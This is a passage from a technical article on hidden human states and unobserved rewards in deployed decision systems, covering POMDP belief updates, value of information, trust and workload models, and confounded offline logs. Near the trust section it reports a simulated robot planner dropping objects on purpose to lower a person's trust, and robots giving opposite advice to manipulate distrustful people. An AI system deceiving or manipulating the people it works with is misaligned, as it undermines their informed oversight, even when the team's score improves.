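# Hidden user and operator states and unobserved rewards in deployed decision systems

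## States and rewards that a deployed system cannot see

A deployed decision system is a program in live use that chooses a series of actions, such as which article to show a reader, how fast to run a pump, or what to say to a caller. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with such programs, models this process as a loop in which the system receives information about its situation and acts, the situation changes, and a number called the reward records how good the result was. In the simplest models, the system can observe the reward and everything that matters about its situation. Systems that deal with people can rarely observe either in full. Whether a person is tired, confused or annoyed affects both what they do next and how well the exchange is going, but no sensor measures it directly.

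*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019), an early statement of the problem, lists nine obstacles to moving reinforcement learning from the laboratory to production, three of which concern hidden states or rewards. Almost every real system observes only part of its state; a recommender system, for example, cannot observe its users' mental state. The reward is often unspecified, because a system's owners have no clear picture of what they want, and training on one metric reveals others that they also need to protect. Rewards can also come late, since it may take weeks to find out what a user thought of a recommended item.

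Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also observed that a hidden state often looks like randomness or a drift over time in the logs. For example, one caller may put up with a repeated question and the next may hang up because of a mood that nobody recorded. They kept the nine obstacles separate, and most of the evaluation formulas they proposed add up recorded rewards. But the obstacles are connected, because a system that cannot see a state generally cannot see a reward that depends on it.

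### An automated phone line

In a simple example, a caller to an automated phone line is either calm or frustrated at any moment. Each time the caller speaks, the line can continue with the request, reprompt (ask the caller to repeat it) or transfer the caller to a person. The line cannot observe the caller's mood, but it has a detector that analyses tone of voice and outputs "calm" or "frustrated", sometimes wrongly. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2012), a handbook chapter, lists spoken dialogue systems among the applications of the model described below, along with medical treatment planning and human-robot interaction.

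The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next and how good the outcome is, whether or not the system can see it. An observation is what the system receives at each step, here the detector's report. An action is one of the three moves. The true reward is the quantity the system is meant to increase. For the phone line, it is 1 if the caller ends the turn calm and 0 if not, minus 0.4 whenever the line transfers the caller, because a transfer uses staff time. A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on what the system has seen so far.

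The standard model of acting when the state is hidden is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, and not on how the situation arose. Karl Johan Åström described the general framework in 1965, and operations researchers developed it before it reached artificial intelligence. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define a POMDP as a tuple (S, A, T, R, Ω, O). For the phone line, with invented numbers, the parts are these:

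- S is the set of states: calm and frustrated. (A transfer leads to a third state, the end of the line's part in the call, which is visible and needs no estimating.)
- A is the set of actions: continue, reprompt, transfer.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Continuing leaves a calm caller calm with probability 0.9 and calms a frustrated one with probability 0.2. For reprompting the figures are 0.8 and 0.1.
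- R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for action a in state s. Continuing is worth 0.9 with a calm caller and 0.2 with a frustrated one, and reprompting 0.8 and 0.1. A person leaves nine callers in ten calm whatever their mood, so a transfer is worth 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 in both states.
- Ω is the set of observations: the two possible reports.
- O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observation o when action a has led to state s′. After the line continues, the detector reports "frustrated" for 80% of frustrated callers and for 20% of calm ones. A reprompt draws a longer answer, and the figures improve to 90% and 10%.

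The system's goal is to maximise the expected sum of rewards over time, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

On these numbers, a reprompt earns less than continuing, whatever the caller's mood. It may still be the right move early in a call, because the longer answer makes the detector more accurate and the line can use that information in later turns. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that a POMDP does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information about it. Every action does some of both, and the best policy takes both effects into account.

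### Planning without ever seeing a reward

A planner is an algorithm that computes a policy from a complete model, including the reward function R, so it doesn't need to observe rewards. A learner has to discover some or all of the model from experience, so hidden rewards can prevent it from learning R.

The planner works from a belief, a probability distribution over the possible hidden states given all actions and observations so far, which it revises after every turn. Kaelbling and colleagues define the expected reward of an action under belief b as

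ρ(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a),

that is, the reward in each state weighted by the probability of that state. Suppose it is the last turn of the call and the belief puts the chance of frustration at 0.3. Continuing is then worth 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, against 0.5 for a transfer, so the line should continue. At a belief of 0.8 continuing is worth 0.34 and the line should transfer. The switch comes at 4/7, or about 0.57. With more turns to come the planner adds the discounted value of the beliefs that each action might lead to, but the principle is the same. Nowhere in the calculation does the line receive a reward. It needs only the function R, which its designers wrote down before the first call.

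Kaelbling and colleagues concede that this looks strange, since the agent seems to earn reward for merely believing that it is in a good state. They answer that a belief computed from a correct model gives the true probabilities of the states, so ρ is the true expected reward. This argument is sound, but it depends on the model being correct. If a new microphone makes the detector worse, the planner's beliefs and expected rewards become wrong, and there is no visible reward to expose the error.

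A learner that does not know R is in a worse position. Q-learning, one of the most common learning algorithms, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run value of each action in each state and revises it after every step:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)).

Here α sets the size of the revision and r is the reward just received. If r never arrives, the right-hand side cannot be computed and the estimate stays at its initial value. Better sensing of the caller does not fix this on its own, because a line that detected callers' moods perfectly but had no information about how much each outcome matters would still have nothing to maximise.

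An intermediate case is a system that has R but must learn how the world behaves. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021) study this case in *Sublinear Regret for Learning POMDPs*. They note that an agent that does not know the state does not know the reward either, so they let its actions depend only on past actions and observations. Their algorithm alternates between two phases. In the first, it repeats each action for a fixed number of steps to estimate T and O from the observations. In the second, it acts on a plan computed from those estimates. They measure success by regret, the total true reward lost compared with always following the best policy. Over N steps the regret grows no faster than N^(2/3) × √(log N), up to a constant, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. The proof needs strong assumptions, including that every action can lead from any state to any other, but it shows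 that a system that has R can, in principle, learn to act well without seeing any rewards.

The algorithm of Xiong and colleagues is given the number of hidden states, which is two for the phone line. It can estimate how each state behaves from observations alone, but not which state is "calm" and which is "frustrated". The function R has a row for each label, so someone has to match the rows to the estimated states. If they are matched backwards, the line transfers calm callers and keeps frustrated ones. Xiong and colleagues suggest using outside knowledge to match them. For the phone line, a person could listen to a few calls from each group. A learner that observed its rewards would get the matching from the data.

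### What a visible reward gives away

That last point holds more widely, because a reward that depends on the state carries information about the state. Suppose the line's belief that the caller is frustrated is 0.3 and it continues. The probability that the caller ends the turn frustrated is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.31. A "frustrated" report from the detector raises that probability to about 0.64. The reward for continuing is 0 exactly when the caller ends the turn frustrated, so if the line could see its true reward, it would know the caller's state at the end of each turn, and a reward of 0 would raise the probability to 1.

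Most rewards are less revealing than this one, but they still help. Izadi and Precup (2005), in *Using Rewards for Belief State Updates in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, pointed out that the usual methods update the belief from actions and observations but ignore the reward. They added the reward to the update and found, on several standard test problems, that this could lead to faster and better solutions. Cao and Guo (2007), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes With Reward Information*, add that the best policy using the reward history does no worse than the best policy using observations alone. This follows because a policy can ignore the rewards.

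A policy can fail in deployment if its designers let it rely on information that is available only during training. Baisero and Amato (2021) note in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* that rewards are often available during offline training but absent when the system runs. Suppose human listeners score every turn of the recorded calls, and the designers give the policy the last score as an input. The policy will learn to depend on that score, which will be missing in live use. Baisero and Amato therefore use the reward to rank behaviour but exclude it from what the agent observes.

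Much of learning theory instead assumes that the learner can see the reward. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles*, define the reward as a function of the observation, and their learner sees its value at every step. This assumption is convenient and often reasonable. It holds, for example, for a robot that earns a point for reaching a visible marker. It holds for the phone line only if the designers redefine the reward as a function of the detector's report. The theorem would then guarantee a policy that is nearly the best at producing "calm" reports, but it would guarantee nothing about callers.

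Baisero and Amato prove that a model can predict observations well and still lack the information needed to determine the reward. Their result concerns predictive state representations, which have no hidden states and keep only what is needed to predict future observations. In one of their examples, a robot goes back and forth along a corridor, loading at one end and unloading at the other, and observes only whether it is at the loading end, at the unloading end or in between. The reward depends on whether the robot is carrying anything, but the predictive model drops that fact because it makes no difference to what the robot will observe next. The full model has ten states, and the predictive one uses five numbers. A phone line could have the same problem, because a resigned caller and a satisfied one may sound alike for the rest of the call.

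### Why the reward goes missing

Often the reward is something a person feels but does not report. If a caller ends a turn annoyed, says "fine" and carries on, the annoyance determines the true reward for that turn, but nothing records it.

Surveys are of limited help because few people answer them, and those who do are not typical. Suppose 300 of 1,000 callers are frustrated, and 10% of the frustrated callers and 2% of the calm ones fill in a survey. Then 30 of the 44 replies come from frustrated callers, so 68% of respondents are frustrated, compared with 30% of all callers.

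In other cases the reward comes after the decision it should inform. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues mention online advertising and drug therapies, where the reward can take months to arrive. Designers may instead use a surrogate outcome, an early measurement used to predict the later reward.

The least obvious cause is that the equipment used to measure rewards in training may be missing after deployment. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) describes robots that learn to fold clothes, open doors and handle fluids. The robots act on camera images, but computing their rewards during training requires extra equipment such as thermal cameras, motion capture and accelerometers, which may be too costly or awkward to install where the robots will work. The equivalent for the phone line is a pilot study in which paid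 callers state their mood after every turn.

A deployed system with a fixed policy and a single objective no longer needs to observe its reward if the world does not change. A system that goes on learning does need to, and Vamplew and Foale show that some systems with several objectives need to even after they have stopped learning. In their example, the score of an episode is the lower of two totals. The first move adds 4 points to one total at random, and the second lets the agent add 4 points to whichever total it chooses. An agent that sees the first reward adds to the other total and scores 4 every time. An agent that does not see it has to guess and averages 2, because half of its episodes end with 8 points in one total and none in the other. If a different first move guarantees 3 points in each total, the second agent should choose it. The best policy therefore depends on whether the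 agent can see the reward. Vamplew and Foale recommend that designers who expect the reward to be unavailable after deployment train a model of it first, and then train the agent on the model's output from the start.

### Unobserved, sparse, delayed and noisy rewards

An unobserved reward is easy to confuse with three better-known nuisances.

| Reward | What reaches the system | Phone-line example |
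|---|---|---|
| Unobserved | No number, though the reward still counts | The caller ends the turn annoyed and gives no sign of it |
| Sparse | A number every turn, nearly always zero | The line receives 1 on the turn that solves the caller's problem and 0 on all others |
| Delayed | The right number, long after the action | The caller renews a contract three weeks later |
| Noisy | A number every turn, with random error | The caller scores each turn on the keypad and sometimes hits the wrong key |

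When rewards are sparse, a system can still learn from each zero that its last action earned nothing, but it can't learn this when the reward is unobserved. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) shows that this difference changes what a learner does. In its example, a corridor has a small coin close to the start and a large coin further off, and the learner assumes the best about anything it has not yet checked. If it sees every reward, it tries both coins and ends up with the large one. If it can't see what the coins are worth, it takes the small coin forever, because that coin is nearer and nothing corrects the learner's first assumption. Adding plenty of visible, informative rewards elsewhere in the corridor does not help.

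A system's task stays the same when the system can no longer see the reward. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who gives rewards and then leaves the room. The supervisor would still give the same rewards if present, so the definition of good behaviour has not changed. In monitored Markov decision processes, a separate process called the monitor determines whether the system sees the true reward at a given step.

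Noise is the mildest of the four when its errors average to zero, because they then cancel out over enough calls. The frustration detector provides a proxy signal, a measurable quantity used in place of the true reward and imperfectly correlated with it. Its errors do not average to zero, because if it misses quiet anger, it misses it every time, and more data only narrows the estimate around a wrong figure.

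### The problem in 2026

Seven years after the list of nine obstacles, the field has made the most progress where some measure of reward is still available after launch. In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) use the term "measurable deployment" for a system that cannot reach the best possible policy but still receives a reward signal after launch, and they argue that such a system should never stop learning. One of their cases is Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool that handled over 400 million requests a day. Its developers retrained it on users' reactions in cycles of one and a half to two hours, after which it showed 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted 28% more of those it made. Another is Lyft's ride-hailing matching system, which learned from each pairing of driver and rider and brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue.

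Behdin and colleagues count click-through rates, revenue and acceptance rates as reliable feedback. Revenue may well be what a company wants, but an accepted suggestion can still contain a bug, and a click shows that a headline drew the reader in but little about whether they liked the article. Clicks and acceptances are therefore proxies by the definitions above. The gains at Cursor are gains in the proxy, and they count as gains for programmers to the extent that the proxy tracks how much the suggestions help them.

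The paper's argument covers only deployments where a signal "exists and can be trusted", which excludes a phone line with a fallible detector. It contrasts a robot vacuum cleaner in the factory, where instruments can score every test, with the same machine in a home, where feedback is sporadic at best. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) reports partial observability and delayed rewards in the control of a research factory's energy supply, so hidden states can also arise without a person concealing them. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of systems that interact with people, finds that these systems often cannot gather enough exploratory data to learn about each individual from live use alone. It proposes that designers also analyse the logs between deployments and redesign the system then. Designers could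 also use that time to collect the rewards that live use does not supply, for example by having people listen to a sample of calls.

Behdin and colleagues write, "When reward is absent entirely, there is nothing to learn from." This is true of a learner that must discover the reward function from its own rewards, but not of every learner. The algorithm of Xiong and colleagues learns how its environment behaves, and how to act well in it, without observing any reward. It still needs a reward function that somebody has already written down correctly.

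## Estimating a person's hidden state from noisy signals

To revise its belief after a turn, a planner combines what its last action probably did to the person with what the sensors then reported. Assume for now that its model of the person (T, O and R) is correct. (A system that learns the model from data will get parts of it wrong, which is a separate problem.)

### The belief update

The update has two steps. The prediction step works out where the last action a has probably left the person, before any new evidence arrives:

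b⁻(s′) = Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s).

The Bayes step then weights each state by how likely it was to produce the observation o, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) b⁻(s′) / Σₓ O(x, a, o) b⁻(x),

where x runs over all the states.

Take the phone line again, with new numbers that serve this example only. The line's belief that the caller is frustrated is 0.2, and it reprompts. A reprompt frustrates 30% of calm callers, and 90% of frustrated callers stay frustrated. The prediction step gives

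0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42.

The caller answers, and the tone detector either fires, which means that it reports frustration, or stays silent. It fires on 80% of frustrated callers and 10% of calm ones. If it fires, the belief becomes

(0.42 × 0.8) / (0.42 × 0.8 + 0.58 × 0.1) = 0.336 / 0.394 = 0.85.

If it stays silent, the belief becomes

(0.42 × 0.2) / (0.42 × 0.2 + 0.58 × 0.9) = 0.084 / 0.606 = 0.14.

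The belief more than doubled before the detector produced any output, because the line's model accounts for the fact that reprompts annoy people. The effect of a detection therefore depends on the belief predicted before it. After a turn that rarely upsets anyone, with a predicted belief of 0.05, the same detection would raise the belief only to 0.30.

Each time the detector fires, the odds of frustration are multiplied by 8 (0.8 / 0.1), and each time it stays silent, they are multiplied by 2/9 (0.2 / 0.9). Weak evidence therefore adds up over a call. If the caller's mood did not change and the detector fired a second time, the belief would rise from 0.85 to 0.98. But the multiplication is valid only if the detector's errors on different turns are independent, given the caller's mood. The detector may misread a calm caller with a naturally harsh voice on every turn, and the update will then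 count each repeat of the same mistake as new evidence. The designers can fix this by adding the caller's usual voice to the state, but this makes the model larger.

### From a belief to a decision

Suppose the line now has to choose between continuing and transferring the caller. The rewards, again chosen only for this example, are 1 for continuing with a calm caller, −2 for continuing with a frustrated one, and −0.5 for transferring either. Weighting each reward by the belief, as before, gives continuing an expected reward of 1 − 3b, where b is the believed probability that the caller is frustrated. Transferring is now better when b is above 0.5, so the line transfers the caller after a firing and continues after a silence.

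The threshold depends only on the payoffs. If the penalty for continuing with a frustrated caller were 5 instead of 2, the line should transfer at any belief above 0.25, even though about three in four callers just above that threshold would be calm. A better detector would move the beliefs further from the threshold without changing it.

### The value of information

Without the detector, the line would have to act on the predicted belief of 0.42. Continuing is then worth 1 − 3 × 0.42 = −0.26, which is bad but better than the −0.5 for a transfer. With the detector, the line transfers in the 39.4% of cases where it fires and continues in the other 60.6%, where continuing is worth 0.584 on average. The expected payoff is

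0.394 × (−0.5) + 0.606 × 0.584 = 0.16.

The difference, about 0.42, is the value of information: the expected payoff of choosing after seeing an observation, minus the expected payoff of the best choice without it. (It matches the predicted belief only by coincidence.)

If the model is correct, this value is never negative, since the report can always be ignored. It is zero when no report would change the action. For example, at a predicted belief of 0.1, the belief rises only to 0.47 if the detector fires, so the line continues whether or not it fires. With these numbers, the detector is useful only when the predicted belief is between about 0.11 and 0.82.

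The line could also ask callers whether they would rather speak to a person. If they always answer correctly, asking gains 1.5 for each frustrated caller when the belief is below the threshold, because the line would otherwise have continued. Above the threshold, it gains 1.5 for each calm caller, because the line would otherwise have transferred them. The average gain per caller is 1.5 times the smaller of b and 1 − b, which is 0.63 at a belief of 0.42. After the detector reports, the average gain is only about 0.2, whatever it reports. If being asked annoys callers by the equivalent of 0.3, the line should ask only if it has no detector.

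Annoyance can also change the caller's state, which does more harm than the moment of irritation alone. If the line had continued at once, at its original belief of 0.2, the expected reward would have been 0.4. After the reprompt, and with the detector's help, it is 0.16. The harm from the reprompt lowered the expected reward by 0.66, and the information gained raised it by 0.42. The reprompt may still have been necessary if the line had failed to recognize the request, but it was a poor way to find out about the caller's mood. A gentler question that gave the detector as much information would raise the expected reward if it frustrated fewer than about 12% of calm callers.

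In all these sums, information has value only because it improves a later decision. But some systems are meant to gather information, such as one that only reports an operator's condition to a supervisor. *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* (Araya, Buffet and colleagues, 2010) lets the reward depend on the belief itself, so that a system can receive a higher reward for being less uncertain. The paper shows that if this reward is a convex function of the belief, the long-run value is convex too. Designers can therefore approximate the reward with straight-line pieces, the form that standard planning methods use.

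### Tracking what a user wants

Researchers first applied this method to conversation to deal with speech recognition errors. *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, a review of the field by Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013), estimated that recognisers got 15% to 30% of words wrong in cars and public places. The hidden state in these systems is mainly the user's goal.

*Spoken Dialogue Management Using Probabilistic Reasoning* (Roy, Pineau and Thrun, 2000) describes what was probably the first such system, built for a prototype nursing-home robot called Flo. Users could ask Flo for the time, their medication schedule or the television listings, or send it to another room. The model had 13 states and 20 actions. Half of the actions carried out requests and the other half asked for clarification. In one exchange, the user wanted Flo to go to the bedroom, but the recogniser produced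 "that that hello be", so Flo asked for confirmation. The next recognised phrase, "the bedroom any i", was partly nonsense but reduced the uncertainty enough for Flo to go.

Exact planning was impractical even for this small model. A seven-state version took 729 seconds to solve, so for the full model Roy and colleagues replaced the belief with the most likely state and a measure of overall uncertainty. In 100 simulated dialogues, this manager earned an average reward of 230.7 per dialogue, compared with 49.7 for a conventional manager that treated the current state as known. The simulator generated users from the planner's own model, so the true goal was always available for scoring, but the planner's assumptions were also guaranteed to hold.

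Three people then tried both managers on the robot and labelled each of its actions as correct, acceptable or wrong. Errors per request fell from 0.55 to 0.10 for the first user, from 0.83 to 0.10 for the second and from 0.36 to 0.18 for the third, whose speech the recogniser handled best. The users knew what they had asked for, so their labels are about as good a ground truth as a hidden state can have. But there were only three users, and Roy and colleagues called the test preliminary.

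They also found the robot too cautious, because it kept asking questions until it was almost certain. This follows from the value of information under the robot's rewards: +100 for a correct action, usually −100 for a wrong one and −1 for a relevant question. If a question were sure to settle the matter, asking would be better than acting until the robot was 99.5% certain. Real answers are noisier, which lowers that threshold, but a penalty of 1 still does little to discourage questions. Roy and colleagues suggested increasing the penalty with each further question.

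An equipment fault can also cause a strange observation. *Planning and Acting under Uncertainty* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2013, dating from 2001) describes a tour guide system for the Forbidden City. Its 40 states combined the visitor's request with the condition of the system, such as normal, noisy or silent. When the belief indicated a broken microphone, the system could start troubleshooting instead of asking the visitor to repeat the question. Phone systems also need to tell equipment faults from user behaviour, since a bad connection and a sullen caller can both produce short, unclear answers.

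Later systems were far larger. Young and colleagues note that even a moderately sized one can have more than ten billion states. Developers made this manageable by tracking only the most likely interpretations, or by splitting the user's goal into parts, such as the type of venue and its area, and keeping a belief for each. In a live trial in 2010, members of the public who called a Pittsburgh bus information line reached either a hand-coded system that had been refined over a long time or one of two newer systems based on POMDPs. The hand-coded system succeeded slightly more often when speech recognition was good, and the other two did better when it was bad. This matches the theory, because a belief adds little when the observations already reveal the state.

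Ground truth is harder to obtain from the public than from paid test subjects. Experimenters know a paid subject's goal because they assign it, although a person pretending to need a bus may not talk like one who does. With real callers, nobody has recorded the goal. According to Young and colleagues, many callers who are asked whether they got everything they wanted will say yes out of politeness, or no because they expected the impossible. The researchers concluded that systems would not learn well from live users until some technology could measure a user's emotional state accurately.

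### Models of emotion

A person's emotional state can be part of the hidden state like any other variable, but believable values for T and O are hard to find. *Affect Control Processes* (Hoey, Schröder and Alhothali, 2013) takes its transition model from affect control theory, a sociological theory that places every identity and behaviour at a point in a three-dimensional space: evaluation (bad to good), potency (weak to strong) and activity (calm to excited). Each scale runs from −4.3 to +4.3. Survey participants rated "professor" at [1.7, 1.8, 0.5] and "student" at [1.8, 0.7, 1.2].

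Events move these impressions. A professor who yells at a student seems less nice and more excited than professors usually do. The theory measures the mismatch by the deflection,

D = Σᵢ wᵢ (fᵢ − τᵢ)²,

where f is the usual sentiment, τ is the impression after the event and the weights w are normally 1. If yelling left the professor at [−0.3, 1.4, 1.9], an invented figure, the professor's share of the deflection would be 4 + 0.16 + 1.96 = 6.12. Giving advice would leave the impression almost unchanged and the deflection close to zero. The theory holds that people find deflection unpleasant and act to reduce it, and experiments have found that people are less likely to do things that cause a lot of it.

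Hoey and colleagues built a model called BayesAct on this theory. It uses the principle to predict what a person will do and feel next, and corrects the prediction with new observations. BayesAct keeps a probability distribution over the three-dimensional space, so it can represent that a user is probably either angry or delighted without reducing the two to a meaningless average. Hoey and colleagues used it in an exam-practice tutor and in a system that helps a person with Alzheimer's disease wash their hands.

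The survey ratings are the theory's main empirical basis, and they are stable even with a few dozen raters. But they measure what words mean to members of a culture on average, so they cannot confirm that the model is right about how one student feels during one exercise. Hoey and colleagues also assume that some other component has already converted the user's voice or face into a point in the space, which is the unreliable part for a phone line.

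### Trust in a robot

An operator's trust in a machine has a more visible effect than a caller's mood, because people who distrust a machine tend to interrupt it. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) studied a person and a robot arm clearing a table that held three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Each time the robot reached for an object, the person could let it go ahead or step in. A success earned 1 point for a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. A failure lost no points for a bottle, 4 for the can and 9 for the glass. Stepping in earned nothing.

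They modelled trust as a number from 1 to 7 that rises after the robot succeeds and falls after it fails. In their model, a person lets the robot go ahead with probability

S(q r₁ + (1 − q) r₀), where S(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here q, which depends on the person's trust, is their estimate of the robot's chance of success, and r₁ and r₀ are the points for success and failure. If q rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the probability rises from 62% to 71% for a bottle, from 27% to 80% for the can and from 5% to 86% for the glass. A person's reaction to the glass therefore reveals much more about their trust than their reaction to a bottle does.

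Chen and colleagues estimated the trust model from 222 online participants and then compared two robots that never failed. One ignored trust and moved the glass first because it was worth the most. The other planned with the trust model and moved the bottles first and the glass last. Among 201 online participants who watched videos of the robot, those with the second robot stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. Among 20 people in a room with a real robot, the reductions were 100% and 71%. Teams with the second robot scored significantly more points in both experiments.

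The experimenters used a questionnaire by Muir as the ground truth for trust. After each move, participants answered four questions about the robot's predictability, its reliability, their faith in its future performance and their overall trust, and the experimenters averaged the answers into one score. The robot estimated trust from its model without seeing these scores, so they provide an independent check. Participants who reported more trust stepped in less. But average reported trust did not differ significantly between the two groups, and Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to early successes having a larger effect. The trust model also described the original participants' choices only slightly better than a model without trust (log-likelihoods of −153.37 and −156.40), despite having more parameters. The experiments are good evidence that moving the bottles first helps, but weaker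 evidence that the estimated quantity is trust.

In further simulations the glass slipped nine times out of ten, so the team did better if the person stepped in. The planner had the robot reach for the can first, purely to gain information from the person's response. If the person let it go ahead, this indicated that trust was too high, and the robot dropped the bottles on purpose so that the person would take over the glass. This policy scored −1.36 on average, against −1.65 for a policy that maximised trust. Dropping the bottles is a form of deception, although it improves the team's score.

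*ToP-ToM* (2023), a later paper on trust-aware robots, describes earlier work in which a robot's manipulative behaviour damaged cooperation in the long run. That work compared two models of distrustful people, who either ignored the robot's advice or did the opposite. If a person does the opposite, the robot can get a door closed by recommending that it stay open. If the robot wrongly predicts this reaction, it would give bad advice instead of helpful advice.

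For robots that work under supervision, *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) uses takeovers as the main sign of low trust. The belief update also accounts for the type of incident and whether the robot handled it successfully. These details matter because taking over from a robot that is about to fail is good supervision and may be weak evidence of the person's general trust.

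### Workload and fatigue

Asking operators how they feel every few seconds is impractical, so *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) inferred two hidden states, trust and workload, from people's behaviour. Online participants searched simulated buildings for gunmen, helped by a robot whose advice was right 70% of the time. They searched each building in either light armour, which took 3 seconds plus a 20-second penalty if gunmen were present, or heavy armour, which always took 7 seconds. The robot's reports had three levels of transparency: a recommendation alone, a recommendation with a sensor reading, or both plus seven thermal images.

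Akash and colleagues observed whether each participant followed the robot's advice and how long they took to decide. From data on 196 participants, they estimated that a person in the high-trust state agrees with the robot 97.9% of the time, and a person in the low-trust state disagrees 99.7% of the time. Decisions took about 0.7 seconds on average under low workload and 3.0 seconds under high workload.

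With numbers like these, the "trust" state is almost a record of the last answer. Participants started with an estimated 0.87 probability of high trust, and a single refusal cuts that to 0.13 if the prediction step is left out. The study did not use a questionnaire to check whether refusals came from distrust, and participants could also have refused to save time. When the robot recommends light armour, gunmen are present 30% of the time, so following the advice takes an average of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds, against 7 for heavy armour. A participant with no other evidence should therefore refuse every recommendation of light armour and accept every recommendation of heavy armour. The model would represent this consistent rule as trust that repeatedly falls and recovers. Akash and colleagues did estimate a probability above 91% that participants would move to or stay in high trust after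 a heavy-armour recommendation, which they attributed to the participants' caution.

The model is still useful, because a controller that chooses how much to show needs to predict compliance, whatever its cause. The controller adjusted transparency from building to building, using a reward that weighed correct decisions against speed. It planned with a common shortcut that assumes the hidden state will become fully visible after the next action. The shortcut saves a lot of computing, but it gives the controller no reason to try a setting just to learn about the person, as the robot did with the can of fish.

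Two validation studies, with 100 and 97 participants, compared the adaptive controllers with fixed settings. Fixed high transparency gave the best decisions, and fixed low transparency gave faster ones. The adaptive controllers fell between the two on both measures, and were closer to high transparency when their reward put more weight on correct decisions. Adapting to the estimated states therefore let designers tune the trade-off between decision quality and speed, but did not improve both at once.

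The evidence for workload is similarly indirect. Earlier studies found that people react more slowly when they report a higher workload on a standard survey, but a slow answer can also mean that the participant has looked away from the screen. Akash and colleagues suspected that some of their unsupervised participants had done this, and removed 25 of the original 221 because they took more than about 40 seconds to respond at least once.

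Fatigue is not a state in their model. They treat it as a possible result of high workload, and they kept the validation sessions short to avoid it. An operator on a ten-hour shift will get tired, and both a tired operator and a busy one may answer slowly. Showing less information on the screen may relieve the busy operator, but the tired one needs a break. A system cannot distinguish them by response time alone, so one built for long shifts would need another signal, such as the time since the last break, and a ground truth for fatigue that is not based on response time.

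## Learning from experience when the state was never recorded

A planner needs a model of the person to update its belief. A designer without one has to estimate it from data, and the data most often available are records of people who did the job earlier. For example, a log of 1,000 calls might record whether the human agent continued with or transferred each caller and whether the caller ended up satisfied, but not the caller's mood, which the agents heard and acted on.

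### Why the agents' log misleads

Suppose half of the callers are frustrated and the other half are calm. Agents transfer 90% of the frustrated callers and 10% of the calm ones. Of the calm callers, 90% are satisfied whether the agent continues the call or transfers them. Of the frustrated callers, 20% are satisfied if the agent continues the call and 50% if the agent transfers them.

| Action | Calm callers | Frustrated callers | All callers, as logged |
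|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 405 of 450 satisfied | 10 of 50 satisfied | 415 of 500 (83%) |
| Transfer | 45 of 50 satisfied | 225 of 450 satisfied | 270 of 500 (54%) |

A transfer is never worse than continuing, and transferring everyone would satisfy 70% of callers, compared with 55% if the line continued with everyone. But a learner that has only the last column will estimate that a transfer lowers satisfaction by 29 points, because the agents mostly transferred people who were already frustrated. A phone line trained on this log would stop transferring anyone, and satisfaction among frustrated callers would fall from 47% to 20%.

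Statisticians call this confounding, meaning that a variable missing from the data influences both the action and the outcome. A longer log does not help, because a million calls would give the same two percentages. The percentages would also be the same if the agents had tossed a coin for each caller and continuing really were better, so the log cannot be used to tell the two explanations apart. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) makes the general point that such data do not usually determine the effect of an action without further assumptions or information. The surest remedy is to randomize a small share of the agents' transfer decisions, which breaks the link between mood and action, but this cannot be done for calls already logged.

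### Removing the bias with two proxies

An old log may still contain traces of the caller's mood. Suppose it shows whether the caller pressed keys repeatedly in the menu before reaching an agent, which 70% of frustrated callers and 20% of calm ones do. Suppose also that the designers can run a tone detector over the caller's first words, and that it fires on 80% of frustrated callers and 20% of calm ones. The designers know none of these rates, and they do not know how many callers were frustrated. For the 500 callers with whom agents continued, they can compute the following:

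| Caller's behaviour in the menu | Callers | Detector fired | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed keys repeatedly | 125 | 36.8% | 70.4% |
| Did not | 375 | 22.4% | 87.2% |

Between the two groups, satisfaction falls by 16.8 points while the detector's firing rate rises by 14.4 points, so satisfaction falls about 1.17 points for each point the firing rate rises. Across all 1,000 callers, the detector fires on 50%. Extending the line from a firing rate of 22.4% to 50% gives a satisfaction rate of 55%, the correct figure for continuing with everyone. The same calculation on the transferred callers gives 70%.

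This works because the firing rate and the satisfaction rate are both averages over calm and frustrated callers, with the same weights. When the mix of callers changes, the two rates move together along a straight line. The key presses give two groups of callers with different mixes, and the detector measures how much the mixes differ.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the general method, called proximal causal inference. It uses one proxy on the side of the action (here the key presses, z) and one on the side of the outcome (the detector's report, w). A bridge function h links them by solving

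E[Y | z, a] = Σ_w h(w, a) P(w | z, a)

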